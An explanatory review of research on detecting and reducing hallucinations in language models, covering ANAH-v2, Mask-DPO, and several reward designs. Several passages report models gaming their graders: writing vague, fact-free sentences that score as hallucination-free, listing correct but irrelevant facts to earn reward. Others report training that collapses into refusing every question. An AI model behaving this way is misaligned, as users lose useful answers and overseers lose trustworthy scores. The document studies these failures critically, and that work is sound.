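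This is a clear improvement, but the annotator needs the reference document to choose an answer, and anyone who has the document can give it to the model writing the answers instead. In the team's tests, doing so cut InternLM2-7B's share of hallucinated sentences from 87.84% to 19.02%. The selection rule also favors padded answers, because a sentence with no facts counts as free of hallucination and lowers the answer's rate. Ranking answers makes more sense for producing training data, which is how the team used it the following year.

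### More hallucination in Chinese

Gu and colleagues also used the annotator to compare the 13 models. Without a document, the share of hallucinated sentences ranged from 47.17% for DeepSeek-67B to 87.84% for InternLM2-7B. With a document, it ranged from 5.33% for Qwen1.5-14B to 58.16% for Llama2-7B. These models all date from 2023 and early 2024.

They report that every model did better in English than in Chinese, including those from Chinese developers. When DeepSeek-67B answered questions about people without a document, 54.91% of its Chinese sentences were hallucinated, compared with 15.81% of its English ones. A few single categories went the other way. Both Baichuan2 models did slightly better in Chinese on questions about places without a document, and DeepSeek-7B did far better in Chinese on questions about people with a document (6.73% hallucinated, compared with 44.95% in English).

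Some of the gap must come from how well a model handles Chinese at all. Even with the document, Llama2-7B's rates were between 64.72% and 82.50% in Chinese, but between 10.00% and 20.48% in English. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, who adopted ANAH-v2 as part of a larger benchmark, also put Llama2-7B's high overall rate down mainly to language. (Ziwei Ji is a lead author of both papers.)

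It is less clear how much language explains the other models' results. Gu and colleagues do not show that the Chinese and English questions were equally hard. They also do not report the annotator's accuracy separately for each language, and an annotator that was too strict in Chinese would produce the same pattern.

The overall rates are even harder to interpret. DeepSeek-67B's rate without documents was 33.68% with the first annotator and 47.17% with the final one. Yet when the results are split by language and type of topic, five of the eight rates fell and the other three rose by at most 2.69 points. The overall rate could not have risen by more than 2.69 points if the mix of questions had stayed the same, so the mix almost certainly changed, probably towards Chinese questions, where DeepSeek-67B did worse. Anyone using these figures should compare models within one language.

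### How small detectors have held up since 2024

GPT-4 was still a natural model to compare against when Gu and colleagues first posted their paper in July 2024. Few tests compare ANAH-v2 with newer judges, so the evidence comes mostly from similar detectors.

Hallucination detectors work fairly well on text from models they weren't trained on. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's answers to maths problems. It also worked on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, although other kinds of task remained a challenge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested detectors that read a model's internal activity. These also transferred between models, but all of them did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small detector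 lacks the knowledge to recognise obscure facts as true. That should be less of a problem for ANAH-v2, which checks text against a reference document.

Real errors are a harder test than artificial ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) is a benchmark of false statements in scientific peer reviews. A detector trained on errors that a language model had inserted found all 20 genuine errors in a set of 1,161 real reviews. But its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms, more than 12 for every real error.

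Small trained detectors do little better than chance on difficult cases. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested seven of them on summaries of articles that earlier detectors had disagreed about. When judging whole summaries, all seven scored between 50% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%. Large models did better, but the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only 68.8%. Its score rose to 84.0% when it also saw human labels for nine other summaries of the same article. A vote among o3-mini and three other models scored 80.2%, lower than o3-mini's 84.0%, even though the models had different weaknesses.

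The closest relative of ANAH-v2 in these comparisons is MiniCheck 7B, a fact checker built on a later InternLM model. In tests by Seo and colleagues, it fell from second place to fifth after they corrected faulty labels and removed ambiguous cases. Its final F1 score was 81.2 out of 100, against 88.7 for OpenAI's o1 when given a few worked examples. The gap was widest on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. Extra training on such claims helped another small model considerably, so the weakness is at least partly due to training data.

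Standard tests may underestimate large models as judges. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-checked the cases where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the human labels, and the models' accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points. Part of that rise comes from the method, because re-checking only the disputed cases cannot reveal errors that the model and the original annotators shared.

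There is much less evidence for Chinese. *JointCQ* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in English and Chinese, uses ANAH and HalluQA as its test sets, so later work on Chinese still relies on data from Zhang and his co-authors. An independent Chinese test with naturally occurring errors would be more useful now than another English one.

Small detectors can still match large ones when they only have to check an answer against a given text. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested models that return a label and a probability instead of writing text. At comparing answers with a given text, a 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at 82.7%, for about 1% of the cost. Perplexity's model missed more of the answers with hallucinations (31.5%, against 5.9% for GPT-6 Sol) but wrongly flagged fewer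 good answers (3.2%, against 28.8%). It also trailed by almost four points at spotting contradictions within a text and by almost eight at checking whether an answer followed instructions.

The same study shows that prices have fallen far. GPT-6 Sol cost about 0.4 cents per answer checked. At that rate, labeling all 822,520 sentences in ANAH-v2 one at a time would cost about $3,400 if the documents were of similar length, which is less than Gu and colleagues spent on computing. Perplexity's model could do it for about $28.

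## Using sentence labels to train a more factual model

ANAH-v2 made sentence labels cheap enough to use as training data. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu and colleagues used these labels to teach a chat model which sentences to write more often and which to avoid. They built on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question with one marked as better.

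### How DPO reinforces false sentences

DPO starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen while training changes the other. For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the changing copy writes that answer and π₀(*y* | *x*) the probability that the frozen copy does. The log of their ratio is

*R*(*y*) = log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. For a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻, training tries to reduce the loss

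−log σ(β[*R*(*y*⁺) − *R*(*y*⁻)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

A model writes its sentences in order, so *R*(*y*) is a sum with one term per sentence:

*R*(*sᵢ*) = log [π(*sᵢ* | *x*, earlier sentences) / π₀(*sᵢ* | *x*, earlier sentences)]

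DPO therefore makes every sentence in the preferred answer more likely, including the false ones, and every sentence in the rejected answer less likely, including the true ones. Answers often mix true and false sentences. When Gu and colleagues kept only the best of an untrained model's 32 answers to each test question, ANAH-v2 still marked about a quarter of the sentences as hallucinated.

Mask-DPO uses the same loss but leaves those terms out. For the preferred answer it adds up *R*(*sᵢ*) over the correct sentences only, and for the rejected answer over the hallucinated sentences only. Here is an invented pair of answers about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, with invented values of *R* from partway through training:

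| Answer | Sentence | Correct? | *R* | Counted by Mask-DPO? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | A hei-tiki is a Māori neck pendant. | Yes | +0.6 | Yes |
| Preferred | Usually only men wear it. | No | +0.5 | No |
| Preferred | Carvers usually make it from greenstone. | Yes | +0.3 | Yes |
| Rejected | The hei-tiki comes from New Zealand. | Yes | −0.7 | No |
| Rejected | It has the shape of a bird. | No | −0.4 | Yes |
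| Rejected | People used it for fishing. | No | −0.2 | Yes |

Plain DPO calculates a difference of 1.4 − (−1.3) = 2.7. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.567, down from 0.693 at the start. But 1.2 of the 2.7 comes from making a false sentence more likely and a true one less likely. Mask-DPO excludes those two changes, so its difference is 0.9 − (−0.6) = 1.5 and its loss is 0.621.

The masked sentences still affect training, because each later sentence's probability depends on everything before it. In the example, the model learns to write the true sentence about greenstone straight after a false one about men. An experiment with image captions suggests this could matter. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, trained a model on pairs of single sentences that followed the same opening text. Before training, 52.7% of its captions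 mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. This fell to 4.3% when the opening text was free of hallucinations, but only to 14.3% when it contained them. Training after false text still helped a lot, so the masked sentences may reduce Mask-DPO's gains without eliminating them.

### Training Llama 3.1

Gu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model Meta released in 2024, generate 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions on 2,682 topics. They used ANAH-v2 to label every sentence and scored each answer's factuality as its share of sentences without a hallucination. For each question, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring answer, as the rejected one. They dropped a pair if the two answers were identical, the preferred answer had nothing correct, or the rejected answer had nothing false. They tested the trained model on 177 questions about other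 topics and on 183 requests for biographies.

They compared it with plain DPO on the same data and with FactTune, an earlier DPO method that uses FActScore to choose its preference pairs. They also evaluated the results with FActScore itself, which checks individual facts.

| Factuality score (%) | ANAH questions, judged by ANAH-v2 | ANAH questions, judged by FActScore | Biographies, judged by FActScore |
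|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 49.19 | 19.43 | 30.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 53.44 | 21.92 | 40.47 |
| FactTune (8B) | 56.83 | 22.67 | 37.97 |
| Plain DPO (8B) | 68.44 | 23.43 | Not reported |
| Mask-DPO (8B) | 77.53 | 25.56 | 39.39 |

Plain DPO with ANAH-v2's labels produced about two thirds of the gain on the ANAH questions, and masking added the rest. The proportions are nearly the same under both judges, which is good evidence that masking helps. The labels mattered too. FactTune and plain DPO train in the same way, but the pairs chosen with ANAH-v2 gave better results even when FActScore was the judge, although by less than one point.

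The size of the improvement is much less certain. Mask-DPO used ANAH-v2 both to choose the training pairs and to score the result, so the model may have learned to write sentences that ANAH-v2 wrongly accepts. The score rose 28 points when measured with ANAH-v2, but only six with FActScore. FActScore's low scores for every model suggest that it rejected many true facts, but it was not used to choose the training data.

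### Fewer errors, but also fewer facts

On biographies, the trained 8B model scored within about a point of the 70B model by writing much less. Its correct facts per answer fell from 16.83 to 12.16, and its incorrect ones fell from 31.57 to 15.24. The 70B model gave almost twice as many correct facts (23.58), along with 31.59 incorrect ones. FactTune scored 1.42 points below Mask-DPO but kept 15.93 correct facts.

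The trained model mostly cut incorrect facts. It wrote 21 fewer facts per answer than the untrained model, and only 22% of that reduction was in correct facts. Random cuts would have made that share about 35%, because 35% of the facts in the untrained model's biographies were correct. Losing one correct fact for every 3.5 incorrect ones is a good trade for a user who can't check the answer, but a percentage score doesn't show the loss.

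Gu and colleagues give an example in which the model explains what a hei-tiki is. Its answer before training included two details that the reference document supports, that the pendant is made of greenstone and that Māori women wore it. The answer after training omits both. It states that the exact purpose of the hei-tiki "is not well-documented", although the document calls it a fertility symbol, and it ends with a line hoping that the answer helps. ANAH-v2 doesn't count sentences with no facts as hallucinations, so an answer with no facts at all would score 100%. Mask-DPO encourages this kind of writing because it reinforces such sentences whenever they appear in a preferred answer.

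To check the quality of the writing, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when another model can predict the text more easily. It fell from 44.20 to 34.91, which they took as a sign that quality may have improved. But vague, formulaic text is also easy to predict, so the drop is weak evidence that the answers were still useful.

They describe the effects on other skills as marginal, which seems too generous. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 52.72% to 47.68%, or about 250 problems if they used the full test of 5,000. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 26.77% to 31.82%. Those scores fit a 198-question version of the test, which would make the gain ten questions. Guessing would score 25%. The fall in maths is therefore better established than the gain in science. Scores on easier maths problems rose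 by about a point, and two coding scores fell by one to two and a half points.

### More topics, and answers in the model's own words

Adding topics helped more than adding questions about the same topics. With a third of the data, the model scored 69.03% after training on one question about each of the 2,682 topics, but 65.04% after training on three questions about each of 894 topics. With two thirds of the data, the advantage of covering every topic shrank to 1.47 points. Such a dataset should probably cover many topics before adding more questions about each one.

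In one test, Llama 3.1 was given the reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered its score by almost ten points, to 39.43%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the different prompts caused the drop, but the sentence counts support a more specific explanation. After training, the model wrote more than twice as many sentences, and both the correct and the hallucinated ones increased. It had apparently learned to write long, detailed answers as if it still had the document, and then invented the details.

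Using answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, raised the score only to 59.43%. Both results suggest that this kind of training works best when it selects among answers the model being trained would give anyway.

### Does training change what the model knows?

Gu and colleagues wanted to explain why the model improved even on test topics that were new to it. They propose that each model has an internal map of topics and tends to confuse those that lie close together. In their view, training on one topic separates it from its neighbours, which also makes answers about those neighbours more accurate.

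To test this, they turned each topic into a vector (a list of numbers) using Llama 3.1's internal activity, then split the training topics into a half nearer to the test topics and a half further away. Training on the near half gave 73.43% and training on the far half 68.94%, a gap of 4.49 points. When they measured distance with vectors from other models, the gap was less than one point, about the same as between two random halves. InternLM2-7B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 2.43 points using its own vectors and at most 1.25 using those from other models.

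This is fairly good evidence that which cases the model represents as similar affects how well the training carries over. It doesn't show that the model's knowledge has changed. Training usually carries over better to similar cases, and a model could learn to be more cautious about a group of related topics without learning anything new about them.

Their second test was supposed to settle that point. If training only makes good answers more likely, an untrained model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. They let both models write up to 256 answers to each question and used ANAH-v2 to pick the best:

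| Answers per question | Untrained (%) | Mask-DPO (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.79 | 70.67 | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.38 | 89.80 | 16.4 |
| 32 | 76.30 | 90.53 | 14.2 |
| 64 | 76.93 | 92.81 | 15.9 |
| 128 | 79.42 | 93.47 | 14.1 |
| 256 | 80.98 | 94.09 | 13.1 |

The gap between the trained and untrained models shrinks from 22.9 points to 13.1, though Gu and colleagues say that it does not gradually close and that this proves training altered the model's knowledge. Some of the shrinkage is unavoidable because the trained model is approaching 100%, and its share of hallucinated sentences is still less than a third of the untrained model's. But ANAH-v2 again both picked and scored the answers, so a model that had learned to write vague sentences, or sentences that ANAH-v2 wrongly accepts, would keep its lead however many attempts the other model had. The untrained model's best of 16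 answers also beat the trained model's single answer, so it could already produce much of what training brought out.

Gu and colleagues acknowledged the risk of using the same model to build the data and judge the result. They also noted that they had used only two test sets and two starting models, and that sentence labels are too coarse. They expected labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but said no suitable annotator existed.

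### Finer labels or simpler ones

Later work has tried units smaller than a sentence. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses small detectors that read a model's internal activity to find names and other specific claims and judge whether each is hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labeled the detectors' training data. While the model is being trained, the detectors read a frozen copy of it, so changes in the model's own internal activity can't distort their judgments. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores individual sentences in a model's reasoning, rewarding each step that the evidence supports as well as a correct final answer.

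In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) object that Mask-DPO needs detailed labels and extra computing. They instead give each whole answer a single label, factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, they swap the two. They also change the loss so that pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer have more influence on training.

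Their results show why ordinary preference data needs some correction. Standard DPO increased the hallucination rate in five of the seven models they tested. With their method, the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. They report improvements in every model, but by their own figures Gemma-2-2B got slightly worse, from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the answers, so they have the same shared-judge problem as Mask-DPO. They didn't compare the two methods directly. Their method is simpler, but an answer labelled factual can still contain a false sentence, and training will reinforce it.

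It is also unclear how well such training works on new kinds of questions. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested several preference-learning methods in *Beyond Under-Alignment* and found minimal gains at best on datasets unlike the training data. Mask-DPO's nine-point gain on biographies looks better, but part of it came from the model saying less.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a program gives each one a reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used this method to try to prevent the loss of detail. If an answer makes *T* claims and *F* of them are correct, its reward is

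*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*B*

where *B* is 1 if another model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The constants λ and μ set the weights of the last two.

They needed the relevance reward because the model learned to earn the other rewards by giving correct but irrelevant facts. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The table gives averages over six sets of questions, all with Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

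| Training | Correct claims (%) | Correct claims per answer | Answers preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Online, accuracy reward only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Online, accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Online, accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The version with accuracy and detail has the best factuality figures in the table but the least popular answers. Chen and colleagues chose the version with accuracy and relevance as their main model. That version has no separate reward for detail, but dividing by *T* + 1 slightly favours longer answers, so one correct claim earns 0.5 and 50 correct claims earn 0.98.

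The DPO row also raises a concern about Mask-DPO. Chen and colleagues' DPO model was almost as accurate as their main model, but GPT-4o usually picked the original model's answers over the DPO model's. Gu and colleagues did not run this kind of comparison, so it is unclear from their paper whether users would prefer the trained model.

An independent replication casts more doubt on the whole approach. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five training methods, including that of Chen and colleagues but not Mask-DPO, and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B. None clearly beat the model without factuality training. On biographies, that model got 35.1% of claims correct, compared with 34.2% after training with Chen and colleagues' method and 33.8% with FLAME, an older method based on DPO. When tested separately in its original setting, FLAME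 did improve factuality, but its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a standard DPO model, well below the 51.2% originally published.

The replication doesn't refute the original results. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, using small add-on modules instead of updating the whole model, and their test in the original setting gave Chen and colleagues' method about a tenth of its published training. Their evidence about the scoring is stronger. For models that wrote long answers, checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered the share of claims scored as correct by about 20 points, a larger change than any training method produced. Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so a model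 trained on its verdicts will often learn to avoid true statements.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler reward, 1 if the evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is easy to apply but favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims earns the reward 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. To keep good answers likely, the method relies on a penalty for drifting from the original model. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) encourages detail more directly by also rewarding the model for including relevant facts it is known to have learned.

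### Rewarding "I don't know"

For short questions, a reward can score an honest refusal differently from a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave one point for a correct answer, zero for declining to answer and minus one for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' argument supports this kind of penalty.

Their training method compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know". If the reward only separates correct answers from all others, both score minus one and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the three-way reward, the refusal scores higher and becomes more likely.

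Without search, this training cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% on average across four question sets, while correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. The two-way reward raised correct answers to 36.7% but also raised wrong ones to 63.3%, because the model stopped declining to answer. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but it also lost almost a fifth of its correct ones.

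This training can also make a model refuse too often. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen early in training with a fixed three-way reward. On a hard question, a group may contain only wrong answers and refusals, so every refusal scores above average. Once the model refuses every time, all the scores are the same and it can't learn from them. Amatya and colleagues used a method that rewards refusals, and their training runs similarly collapsed into refusing when they used the released learning rate or skipped a preparatory stage. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such failures and favours having the model report its confidence and rewarding it for how well that confidence matches its accuracy.
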